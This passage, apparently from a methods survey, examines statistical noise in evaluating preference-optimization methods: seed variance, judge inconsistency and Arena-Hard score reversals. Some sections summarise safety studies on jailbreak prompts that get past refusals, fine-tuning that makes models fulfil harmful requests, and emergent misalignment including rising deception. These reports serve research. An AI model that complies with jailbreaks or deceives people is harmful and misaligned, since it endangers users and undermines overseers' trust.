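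Some reported standard errors also exceed the maximum given by the formula. For one version of UIDPO, the table gives a standard error of 11.4 points at a win rate of 25.0%, which would be possible with about 14 prompts but not with 805. Li and Xu nevertheless take the large value as evidence that this version's answers vary severely in quality. The appendix by Meng and colleagues has a smaller mistake of the same kind, with a standard error of 1.1 points at a win rate of 6.2%, where the maximum is 0.85.

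Li and Xu are more careful in their main text, where they put the combined error of training and evaluation at about ±2.5 points and conclude that the AlpacaEval 2 differences are probably random. This is consistent with UIDPO's raw win rate, which was 2.6 points below SimPO's, with an unpaired standard error of 2.15.

On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored 66.6% and UIDPO 62.7%, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. The gap of 3.9 points is 2.9 standard errors, or 2.0 if the error also includes a seed standard deviation of 1 point. Li and Xu describe the two methods as comparable on all tests. They overlook this evidence because they take the interval to measure how similar a model's answers are to the reference answers, when it gives the uncertainty of the win rate.

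### Large gains and consistent small ones

The gain from preference optimization itself is much larger than the noise. In the four settings of Meng and colleagues, DPO raised the raw win rate over the SFT model by 6.3, 10.2, 10.9 and 12.6 points, or 4.2 to 8.4 unpaired standard errors. Because the SFT model stays fixed, only DPO's training run adds seed noise. Even with a seed standard deviation of 2 points, every gain would exceed 2.5 standard errors. The length-controlled gains are also large, so longer answers do not explain the result. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* rescored the released Llama models and still found DPO 6.6 points ahead of the SFT model.

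Several small gains can also together be good evidence if they have the same sign across different models. Each model has its own training runs, so averaging the gains across models reduces the variation from random seeds much as repeated training would, provided the method helps all the models about equally.

The settings are not independent, however. If the 805 prompts happen to suit a method, they suit it in every setting, so averaging does not remove this shared error. The table compares the two extremes, assuming equal standard errors for length-controlled and raw win rates and a seed standard deviation of 1 point.

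| | SimPO over best baseline | AlphaPO over SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average length-controlled gain over four settings | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| Standard error if the settings are independent | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Standard error if they share all prompt noise | 1.9 | 2.1 |

SimPO's average lead exceeds two standard errors in both cases, so chance variation in the prompts and training runs is unlikely to explain it. AlphaPO's average lead is at most 1.7 standard errors. Pairing at a correlation of 0.5 would put AlphaPO's lead at 2.1 standard errors if the settings were independent, but at only 1.3 if they shared all prompt noise.

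Averaging across settings does not remove bias from the judge or from tuning either. GPT-4 Turbo judged all four settings, so any bias toward one method's style would shift all four results in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues also tuned AlphaPO separately in each setting. If this tuning inflated every score by the 1.7 points calculated above, it would account for most of the average gain of 2.1 points.

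Some evidence for SimPO comes from outside this design. Meng and colleagues entered a SimPO model trained from Gemma-2-9B in Chatbot Arena, where human votes placed it 25th and the original model 36th. These votes came from other judges and prompts, but no DPO version took part, so they provide no comparison between SimPO and DPO.

Meng and colleagues also trained the Gemma model with three similar learning rates. The length-controlled win rates were 71.0%, 71.7% and 72.4%, against 67.8% for a single DPO model. These runs are the closest the SimPO paper comes to repeated training, and all beat DPO by more than 3 points. On Arena-Hard, the same three models scored 58.3%, 58.3% and 59.1%, and DPO scored 58.9%.

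## Experiments that repeat training and evaluation with new seeds

The calculations so far have assumed that retraining changes a model's score with a standard deviation of 1 point. Researchers can check this figure only by training with the same recipe several times. Having one trained model answer the same prompts again takes less compute, but it measures only decoding noise.

### Repeated answers from finished models

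In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary with the decoding seed in nine published models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each model with 20 seeds on three mathematics tests: AIME'24 (30 problems), AMC'23 (40) and MATH500 (500). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The largest were on the two small tests, where a single problem is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points.

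The top of that range, 15 points, is too high for a standard deviation. If the answers are independent, the average of n right-or-wrong answers has a standard deviation of at most 50/√n points, which is 9.1 for 30 problems and 7.9 for 40. The 15 points may instead be the gap between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which would correspond to a standard deviation of about 4 points. That would fit the results of Kim and colleagues, whose two DPO models had standard deviations of 4.0 and 5.7 points on AMC'23 over five decoding seeds. Even at 4 points, the difference between single runs of two equally good models has a standard deviation of 5.7 points.

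Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging over at least ten runs on small tests, but averaging does not remove the effect of differences in equipment. When they ran one model on five computing clusters, its AIME'24 score varied by up to 8 points.

They then retested recently published reasoning models under one protocol, with the same software and hardware and several seeds. The original papers had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, between 1 and 64 answers per problem, and various evaluation programs. Under the common protocol, several 1.5-billion-parameter models scored far below their published AIME'24 results. Many of these models had been made by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, and their gains over it fell within its own variation between seeds. Reinforcement learning on base models such as Qwen2.5-Math produced larger gains, but the resulting models often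 still scored below the instruction-tuned versions. Gains from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) held up best in the retests.

These results cast more doubt on the evidence for the gains than on the training methods, because a real gain of 3 points would be very hard to detect with 30 problems. Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested only finished models, so they could not learn whether a second training run would have done better or worse.

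### Refusals that change between runs

Decoding noise also affects safety tests. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests from the public AdvBench and HarmBench collections to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered every request with five decoding seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

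Larsen counts a request as flipped when its five verdicts are not all the same. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Some of these flips came from the judge, which occasionally gave different verdicts on identical text.

Answers can flip even at temperature 0, where greedy decoding should always produce the same one, because small rounding differences on the GPU can change which token is most likely. Llama gave five identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%. The greedy Arena-Hard scores in *SimPO* may therefore be less repeatable than the temperature setting suggests.

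Flips on single requests largely cancel out in the overall refusal rate. If a model refuses a given request with probability p, five answers to it disagree with probability 5p(1 − p) × [1 − p(1 − p)], which is at least 3.75 × p(1 − p). The highest flip rate was 23.6%, for Llama at temperature 1. The average of p(1 − p) is therefore at most 0.063, and the standard deviation of the overall refusal rate is at most √(0.063/876), or 0.85 points.

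A paper that reports only an overall refusal rate on hundreds of requests therefore loses little by collecting one answer to each. Repeats matter more when a paper draws conclusions from individual requests or from a small set of borderline ones. Larsen's more detailed analysis of Llama counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 verdicts agreed. By that definition, 89% of the 112 copyright-related requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

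### Three training runs of a Greek reasoning model

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek and compared training data and schedules for weeks before measuring how much one configuration's score varied between training runs. To measure this, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model three times with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the add-on's starting values and the order of the data. With greedy decoding on the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

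The scores from the three runs span 7.7 points and have a standard deviation of 4.4. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the usual sampling error for a test of this size at ±3.4 points and describe the training variation as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the training standard deviation is about two and a half times that. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the training standard deviation is wide, from 2.3 to 27.7 points, but even its lower end is above the 1.7-point standard error.

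The low score looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary variation between runs. In that run, the model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs, and its logic score was about 20 points lower. If a method fails in one run out of three, most papers that report a single run would miss the failure, and the rest would report a poor result.

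This experiment led Kirouane and Petrocheilos to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. They had been crediting changes in accuracy to better data selection, a better corpus and a different training schedule, and all of these changes were smaller than 7.7 points. A separate control supported the withdrawal for data selection. Training on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning gave an accuracy of 69.5%, and training on the same number of random examples gave 69.0%. (They also withdrew several findings because of scoring and test-design errors, which had nothing to do with seeds.)

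A difference too small to distinguish from random variation can still be real. Their largest single comparison showed a gap of 6.3 points, and confirming it with 90% power would have taken about 11 seeds per configuration, more than they could afford. But a similar gap appeared when they made the same comparison using all their earlier training runs. Six models trained only on reasoning examples averaged 73.6%, while nine that also had a second phase of ordinary conversations averaged 66.7%. A permutation test, which checks how often random regrouping produces a gap this large, gave p = 0.0008. However, the two groups also used different versions of the corpus, and a test that accounts for this gave p = 0.125, so the effect is likely but not certain.

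The main result did not depend on the seed. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces on Greek questions was mainly in Greek. After fine-tuning, the measured Greek share of the reasoning was 1.00 in all three runs, and the typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. Three runs were therefore enough to show that fine-tuning changed the model's behavior, but far too few to compare accuracy.

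### Verma's small-budget runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), the practitioner's book mentioned earlier as *What Broke & Why*, reports one author's experiments on one or a few GPUs. Scores varied across seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 points, which implies the seed counts given earlier, from about 16 per method to detect a 5-point gain to 99 to detect a 2-point gain. Verma concludes that most of the book's 2-point gains were not defensible. Verma also warns against calculating seed counts from the spread between checkpoints saved during one run, although that spread is easier to measure.

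One of Verma's own mistakes came from a small test set. A checkpoint of a search agent looked best on about 36 questions per dataset, scoring 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions, but it scored only 55.6% and 35.0% on 500 questions per dataset. The 95% margin of error at 36 questions is about 16 points, and Verma had chosen the checkpoint for its high score, so selection bias made a drop likely even without variation in training.

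Even with a larger test set of 500 questions per dataset, two evaluations of another checkpoint gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error is too small to explain this gap, which suggests that the evaluation procedure changed. Verma does not resolve the discrepancy.

Verma also found that results varied less between seeds with 4-bit training, which saves memory by storing the original model's weights as 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The standard deviation fell to about a third of its previous value, which reduced the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7. If true, 4-bit training would make each run cheaper and require fewer runs.

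The evidence for this claim is weak. Elsewhere in the book, Verma compares 32-billion-parameter models on AIME'24 with four seeds each. The 4-bit model averaged 52.5% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, and the 16-bit model averaged 50.0% with a standard deviation of 8.5. Detecting a gain of 4.5 points with those standard deviations would take exactly 7 seeds for the 4-bit model and 56 for the 16-bit model, so the claim probably rests on this comparison. With only four values per format, the 95% interval for the ratio of the standard deviations runs from 0.7 to 11.5, which includes 1, or no difference. Verma calls the comparison a four-seed evaluation, so the seeds may have changed only the decoding. On 30 problems, decoding alone could produce a standard deviation of 8.5 points.

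The same comparison shows the danger of relying on a single seed. In Verma's first result, the 16-bit model led by 6.7 points, but over four seeds the 4-bit model led by 2.5 points. Neither difference was significant.

### New seeds in preference optimization

Several papers retrained preference-optimized models and evaluated them, mostly on tests with checkable answers. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compares 20 variants of DPO on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math, with five seeds each. *CaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about physical events, includes models trained twice with SimPO and twice with KTO. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses DPO to train models that describe a language model's internal states in words. For comparison, *SD-Search* (2026) repeats the reinforcement learning of a model that answers questions with a search tool.

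| Study | Training | Seeds | Result across training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | DPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 49.8%, standard deviation 2.3 points |
| *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* | ORPO, 1.5 billion parameters | 5 | 53.9%, standard deviation 0.6 points |
| *CaveBench* | SimPO, 9 billion parameters | 2 | 57.2% and 57.2% |
| *CaveBench* | KTO, 9 billion parameters | 2 | 47.8% and 50.3% |
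| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | DPO after SFT, 4 billion parameters | 5 | Gain of 0.089 over SFT, standard deviation 0.010 |
| *SD-Search* | Reinforcement learning, 3 billion parameters | 5 | 42.8%, standard deviation 0.8 points |

Large gains remain clear when training is repeated with new seeds. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, the gain from DPO is nine times its standard deviation. The paper compares each DPO model with the SFT model from the same seed, which removes the variation that both stages share. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which replaces the better-or-worse label in DPO with a graded score, reports gains of 9.8 to 15.2 times the standard deviation over three seeds. Smaller gains can also be convincing when training is stable. SD-Search beat AutoRefine, another reinforcement-learning method, on every seed, and its 2.4-point lead is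 nearly five standard errors.

Differences between variants of DPO are less certain. ORPO, which drops the frozen reference model, beat DPO by 4.1 points on GSM8K (p = 0.013), but this lead was not significant at the paper's threshold of 0.0026, which corrects for the number of comparisons. The paper claims 80% power to detect gains of 1 point. But with five seeds and a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is typical of its leading variants, 80% power requires a gain of about 2.8 points, and correcting for multiple comparisons raises that further.

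That study also found that changing the seed may not change the training. For 12 of the 20 variants, the final loss was identical to the last byte under all five seeds, apparently because the software that orders the training data did not use the seed. Five such runs may amount to one run repeated five times, and any spread in their accuracy would then come from decoding or hardware. Researchers can catch this by comparing the final losses before they calculate a standard deviation.

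Scores on a single category of questions can vary more between seeds than the overall score. The two KTO models in *CaveBench* differed by 2.5 points overall but by 6.5 on questions about sequences of four events. The two SimPO models tied overall but differed by 2 points on the same questions. An ablation scored on one category therefore needs more seeds than the main result.

Most of these experiments also repeat only the last stage of training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) instead reruns every stage with three seeds, starting each stage from the checkpoint that the same seed produced. DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. The effect on a later stage of reinforcement learning varied with the model and the measure. If DPO reduces the differences between seeds that arise during SFT, repeating only the DPO stage may miss little of the variation,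 but this evidence comes from three models and one political attribute.

Reward models are another source of variation when they choose or score the training answers. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 study of reward models for summarization and helpfulness, reports that two reward models from different pretraining runs picked a different best answer out of 16 more than half the time. A language model trained against one of them becomes tuned to that reward model's particular preferences. When a method paper uses a single reward model for every seed, its error bars leave out this variation.

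### New seeds in safety training

Alignment researchers often want to know how frequently a model gives harmful answers, and this rate also varies with the training seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two ordinary instruction datasets, with five seeds for each pairing of model and dataset. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench that each model fulfilled.

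Fine-tuning made every model substantially more harmful with every seed, but the size of the increase was less certain. In one example, a Llama model fine-tuned for four passes through one dataset fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. The models answered at a temperature of 0.7, so this range reflects randomness in both training and decoding. Decoding contributes a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points on 440 requests, and five draws with that standard deviation would span 4.6 points on average. Training probably accounts for much of the 9-point range, but Fraser and colleagues chose this example because its range was the widest.

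In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separate the sources of variation more cleanly with a much larger experiment. They started from 75 base models with 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets with three pretraining seeds each. They put every base model through SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples. Each of the 150 resulting models gave 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's safeguards.

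The post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse (95% interval 11% to 37%), the pretraining run for 32%, and the pretraining data for 49%. But the post-training seed hardly changed which prompts the models failed to refuse. Failure rates on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.984 between two models with the same base, and 0.811 between models whose bases shared only their pretraining data.

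In method papers, a paired comparison should remove much of the noise from the choice of prompts, because two models trained from the same base share most of their weak points. But their failures can be correlated across prompts even if one training run happens to produce a model that fails more often on nearly all of them. Pairing would then make a chance difference between two training runs look more precise.

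New post-training seeds also do not test whether a result depends on the pretraining run. Every method paper that starts from Llama-3-8B uses the same run, and its results might not hold for another run on the same data. Publishing the pretraining seed does not guarantee that others can reproduce the run. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed on their own machines, the new models were barely more similar to the original than models trained with different seeds were.

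Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Research on it has favored testing more models and datasets over repeating runs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and 13 datasets but uses only one fine-tuning seed for each of the 104 combinations, citing compute and training time. Its error bars therefore reflect only variation in the evaluation data. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters and evaluated over a million answers with multiple seeds, which reduces decoding noise but need not involve retraining.

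A broad design can still provide good evidence of general patterns, such as the rise in deception that *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found consistently across models. It gives much weaker evidence that one particular model is more susceptible than another. Training ten of the 104 combinations with two more seeds each would have added about a fifth to the number of training runs. If the spread across seeds is similar for all combinations, pooling those repeats would usually estimate the seed standard deviation to within about 30%.

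### Keeping the best seed

Some developers train a model with several seeds and release the best run. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for post-training, describes SFT runs with several seeds for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The developers also tried "model soups", which average the weights of models from different seeds. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the default seed scored 59.9 on average across the tests and the best soup scored 60.2. For the larger model, the scores were 71.8 and 72.5. The best single run did about as well as the best soup, so the developers used that run as the final SFT model at each size.

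Releasing the model from the best-scoring seed is sensible, since users want the best model available. But its score is misleading in a comparison of methods, because it overstates what the recipe usually achieves. The bias disappears if researchers train every later method from the same SFT checkpoint, because all the methods then share its advantage. It remains if they compare their own single SFT run with the released model, which may make their method look worse than it is. Reporting the average over seeds next to the selected score would inform both users and researchers comparing methods.

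### From mathematics to judged tests

Decoding noise shrinks as tests grow. If scores on single answers vary equally on both tests, a standard deviation of 5 points on 30 mathematics problems corresponds to 1.0 point on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2. The large swings that Hochlehnert and colleagues found are therefore mainly a concern for small tests, including the small custom sets in some alignment papers.

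No simple formula converts training variation from one kind of test to another. The worst Greek run lost points partly because its answers lacked a required line. A judge comparing open-ended answers might not penalize that omission, but its verdicts might change a lot with differences in length or tone that would not affect a mathematics score. The safety studies are closer to judged alignment tests because they use language models to classify free-form answers, but a refusal is a simpler outcome than a preference between two helpful answers.

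None of these experiments retrains one DPO recipe several times and reports the spread of its AlpacaEval 2 win rates. The assumed seed standard deviation of 1 point lies within the range they found on other tests, from 0.6 to 4.4 points, but toward the lower end. The choice matters a great deal in the earlier example with 805 prompts, one training run per method and a paired standard error of 1.45 points:

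| Seed standard deviation | Minimum detectable gain |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 1 point | 5.7 points |
| 2 points | 8.9 points |
| 4 points | 16.4 points |

If the seed standard deviation were 2 points, SimPO's average lead over the best baseline in its four settings would fall to between 1.8 and 2.5 standard errors, depending on how much prompt noise the settings share. The missing measurement of that standard deviation would cost only about $430 at the prices used earlier, which covers training an 8-billion-parameter model ten times with DPO and scoring each result on AlpacaEval 2. With ten runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would extend from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate.

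## Experiments that repeat or replace the judge

Judging is the easiest part of an evaluation to repeat, because the trained models and their answers can stay the same. Replacing the judge usually changes the results more than using the same judge again.

### The same judge, asked again

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) collected one answer to each AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard prompt from each of ten chatbots, ranging from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.5. Up to four judges then compared each saved answer with the reference answer ten times, at temperature zero and with identical input. The flip rate in the table is the chance that two verdicts by one judge on the same pair of answers differ.

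| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Largest standard error this adds to an AlpacaEval 2 gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 0.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 1.1 points |

The last column is calculated from the flip rate f, the probability that two verdicts on the same answer differ. The variance of one verdict is at most f/2, so the judge's inconsistency adds at most f/n to the variance of a gain measured on n prompts.

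The paired standard error of 1.45 points in the earlier example already includes noise of this kind. Collecting three verdicts per answer instead of one from a judge like Gemini 2.5 Pro would lower the standard error to about 1.3 points. Spending the same fees on three times as many prompts would lower it to 0.84 points.

Most flips cancel out in the averages. With Gemini as judge, the top one, top three and top five contained the same models in all ten runs, and only nearly tied models changed places. For example, Llama 4 Maverick led Llama 3.3 70B by an average of 0.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, and their order reversed in four of the ten runs, about as often as expected from noise of 0.8 points. Rankings by the Sonnet judges were less stable. With Sonnet 4.5, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of all pairs of runs.

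The choice of prompts still matters more than the judge's inconsistency. Ayyagari resampled the Arena-Hard prompts and found that six of the nine gaps between neighboring models in Gemini's ranking were too small to distinguish from noise. The number was still six after averaging Gemini's ten verdicts on each answer, which removes most of its inconsistency.

Judges are less consistent when the answers are close in quality and the temperature is higher. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, chose 29 pairs of similarly good answers and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare each pair 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. For each judge, the rate was above 20% on eight of the 29 questions. Lowering the temperature to zero reduced the inconsistency but did not eliminate it.

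Yagubyan estimates that 11 votes are needed for the majority to match the 50-vote result with 95% probability. This is useful when a decision depends on a single comparison, but a win rate averages over hundreds of prompts, so it doesn't need a settled verdict on each one.

Repeating a judgment also cannot reveal a judge's preference for the answer in a particular position. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments, presenting the answers in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B picked one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5%, yet both scored above 0.95 for self-agreement on repeated judgments. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked each position almost exactly half the time.

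Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. This result is harder to interpret because the paper describes the order as random but also uses the label "A" for a fixed answer. The figure may therefore partly reflect a preference for one model's answers.

### Different judges, different rankings

Ayyagari gave every judge the same saved answers, so differences between their rankings come from the judges. The ten models being ranked form 45 pairs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 ranked about 3 of those pairs in opposite orders, while Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 differed on about 13. Even Sonnet 4.5 and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, differed on 5. The judges' rankings were more similar on AlpacaEval 2, with at most 3 pairs reversed.

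On MT-Bench, the average grade ranged from 7.6 with Sonnet 4.6 as the judge to 9.6 with Gemini. If authors compared grades from different judges, this gap would obscure the differences between methods.

Ayyagari also tested 15 expected orderings, such as a company's larger model beating its smaller one. With Gemini as judge, 12 held in all ten runs, but only eight held in every run with every judge used to test them. The judge may be right when an ordering fails, because most of the expectations came from product tiers, model generations and public leaderboards.

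One of the failures may be due to a judge favoring its own answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only judge that ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, and all three Claude judges reversed the order. However, Ayyagari limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which cut some of them off, and the judges may have penalized unfinished answers differently. The experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

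Answer length explains only some disagreements. On AlpacaEval 2, three judges preferred Qwen3-235B to Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. When Ayyagari kept only prompts on which a model's answer was within 25% of the reference answer's length, Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 switched to preferring Opus. All three judges also preferred the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B to Qwen3-235B, and they still did under two different adjustments for length.

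Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias: the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. But they measured it on existing answers, in which length varies along with everything else. Dubois and colleagues changed the length on purpose, which is closer to what a training method does when it lengthens answers, and one model's raw win rate moved by more than 40 points.

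A judge can agree closely with human raters and still be biased toward one method. Suppose people rate a new method and its baseline as equally good. If a judge agrees with them on every verdict about the baseline and on 95% of those about the new method, and all its errors favor the new method, it will score the new method 5 points higher. With a standard error of 1.45 points, that false gain looks highly significant. Adding prompts makes it look more certain, because the standard error shrinks while the bias remains.

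Arawjo found the same problem in simulations. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, false positives were most likely when the judge and the human raters agreed almost perfectly. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small consistent bias is easy to detect, and researchers then mistake it for a real effect. In one demonstration, a real judge produced a false finding even though its agreement with people counted as "substantial" and the simulated researchers had combined several judges and checked them on separate data.

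### SimPO's models with a new Arena-Hard judge

The largest change in the literature on preference optimization came after OpenAI withdrew the version of GPT-4 Turbo that had produced the published Arena-Hard scores. Qu and colleagues wanted to use Arena-Hard, so they scored the Llama-3-8B models that Meng and colleagues had released on the original 500 prompts, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The reference answers still came from GPT-4-0314.

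| Model | Win rate in *SimPO*, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Win rate with GPT-4.1 as judge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3% | 26.4% | +23.1 |
| CPO | 5.8% | 22.4% | +16.6 |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.1% | −3.3 |
| DPO | 15.9% | 16.3% | +0.4 |
| R-DPO | 17.2% | 14.5% | −2.7 |
| IPO | 17.8% | 13.4% | −4.4 |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 12.4% | +1.6 |
| KTO | 12.5% | 10.3% | −2.2 |
| SLiC-HF | 6.0% | 7.7% | +1.7 |

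Every preference-optimized model beat the SFT model in the original results and lost to it in the new ones. Most of the reversal comes from the SFT model, which gained 23 points, and the CPO model, which gained 17. The other seven models moved by less than 5 points and kept a similar order, with SimPO first and SLiC-HF last.

The new 95% intervals extend at most about two points on either side of each score. SimPO originally led the SFT model by 20.1 points and now trails it by 6.3, a swing of about 26 points. If each of the four scores has a standard error of about 1 point, the swing is about 13 times its own standard error, so prompt sampling cannot explain it.

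Readers could not have predicted such a change from either set of intervals. Arena-Hard's software computes an interval by resampling one judge's verdicts on one set of answers. If the judge favors a certain style, that preference affects every resample, so it shifts the whole interval without widening it. Detecting the preference requires verdicts from at least two judges.

The new judge is the most obvious explanation for the reversal. The preference pairs used in training came from GPT-4's scores, so the trained models may have learned qualities that GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo score more highly than GPT-4.1 does. GPT-4.1 may also treat length differently. Meng and colleagues reported that CPO's answers were on average 50% longer than SimPO's and suggested that Arena-Hard might favor long answers. If GPT-4.1 favors length more strongly, that could explain CPO's rise, but it would explain the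 SFT model's rise only if that model's answers were also long. CPO's loss includes an SFT term, which might make its answers resemble the SFT model's, but the losses of ORPO and SLiC-HF also include one, and their scores hardly changed.

The answers may have changed too. Qu and colleagues started from the released model files, so they probably generated new answers. Differences in prompt format, decoding settings or software could then change the results. For example, newer tokenizer files for these Llama 3 models sometimes cause the start-of-text marker to appear twice, which can affect scores. An error in loading or labeling a model is also possible.

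Qu and colleagues repeated the test on the hard prompts in Arena-Hard's second version, with GPT-4.1 as the judge and reference answers from OpenAI's o3-mini. The SFT model again came first, with 9.2%, ahead of CPO with 7.4%, DPO with 2.3% and SimPO with 1.8%. This makes the original prompts and reference answers unlikely causes. The judge, the model files and probably the software that generated the answers were the same in both tests, so the repeat cannot show which of these was the cause.

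If the original answers still exist, researchers could have GPT-4.1 judge them for about $50 in total. A low score for the SFT model would mean that the new answers, rather than the new judge, caused the reversal. A high score would suggest that the new judge caused it. In that case, people would have to compare a sample of the SFT and SimPO answers to determine which judge was closer to human preferences.

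Qu and colleagues concluded that results under the new judge may not be comparable with earlier ones and left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation. That is a fair reason not to mix old and new scores, but the omission means that the evidence against preference optimization appears only in an appendix. They did not score their own method, LSC-DPO, in either test, so the results are not evidence for or against it.

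Meng and colleagues also used the retired version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for AlpacaEval 2. Qu and colleagues followed the official AlpacaEval 2 settings, but they name no replacement judge in their description of the evaluation. They may have finished those runs before the retirement or used a substitute.

### Fees and the choice of judge

Some authors cite cost when they replace a judge. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) replaced GPT-4 Turbo with GPT-4o on Arena-Hard, citing mainly GPT-4o's better reliability but also its lower cost. Its results for the released SimPO models differed significantly from those originally reported. The paper attributes the difference to the judges, but it also re-evaluated the models, so newly generated answers could have contributed.

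Fees can also limit an experiment to one judge. *Provably avoiding over-optimization* used a single local model for this reason. Ayyagari used four judges, but chose Haiku 4.5 to check the results with another model family partly because it was cheap. Haiku proved to be the most consistent of the four.

Authors sometimes use one judge for the main comparison and another for ablations. Li and Xu used GPT-4 Turbo to compare UIDPO with SimPO, but Llama-3.3-70B to score variants of UIDPO. Lower fees are a plausible but unconfirmed motive. The ablation therefore shows which parts of UIDPO improve its scores from Llama, and those parts may not improve its scores from GPT-4 Turbo, the judge in the main comparison.

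Other papers avoid judge fees by copying baseline scores. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) takes its ORPO and KTO results from a published source. It trains its own DPO and SimPO baselines but uses the published AlpacaEval 2 score whenever its own is lower, and gives fairness, not cost, as the reason. Taking the higher of two equally noisy scores inflates the baseline by 0.56 standard deviations on average, or about 0.8 points if the correlation across prompts is 0.5 and the seed standard deviation is 1 point. Because this inflation raises the baseline, it doesn't exaggerate MIPO's gains.

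Copied scores can also be hard to recognize. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes extensive tuning of every baseline, but all 12 of its AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for SimPO match the 2024 scores to the last decimal. New training runs would almost certainly have changed some of them, since Gupta and colleagues' reruns of SimPO scored up to 3.7 points lower. These scores were therefore probably copied from the 2024 paper.

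A copied score is safe to use only if the judge and the rest of the evaluation have stayed the same. Suppose researchers copied the SFT model's original Arena-Hard score of 3.3%, then tested the same model with Qu and colleagues' setup as if it were a new method. They would report a 23-point gain for an unchanged model.

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that safety papers use many different judges and often only part of a dataset, sometimes as few as 40 prompts. Testing fewer prompts lowers the cost of one paper, but later researchers then have to rerun every baseline on the same subset to make a fair comparison, which can raise the total cost to the field.

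### Cheap judges and more prompts

Norman and colleagues compared cheap and expensive judges on the same items. In the MT-Bench column below, agreement means that the judge chose the same answer as human experts; ties are excluded. JudgeBench has 350 items with objectively correct labels, in areas such as mathematics and coding.

| Judge | Input price per million tokens | Agreement, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench |
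|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.15 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| GPT-oss 120B | $0.15 | 83.3% | 85.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | $2.00 | 83.0% | 75.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2.00 | 84.9% | 96.4% |
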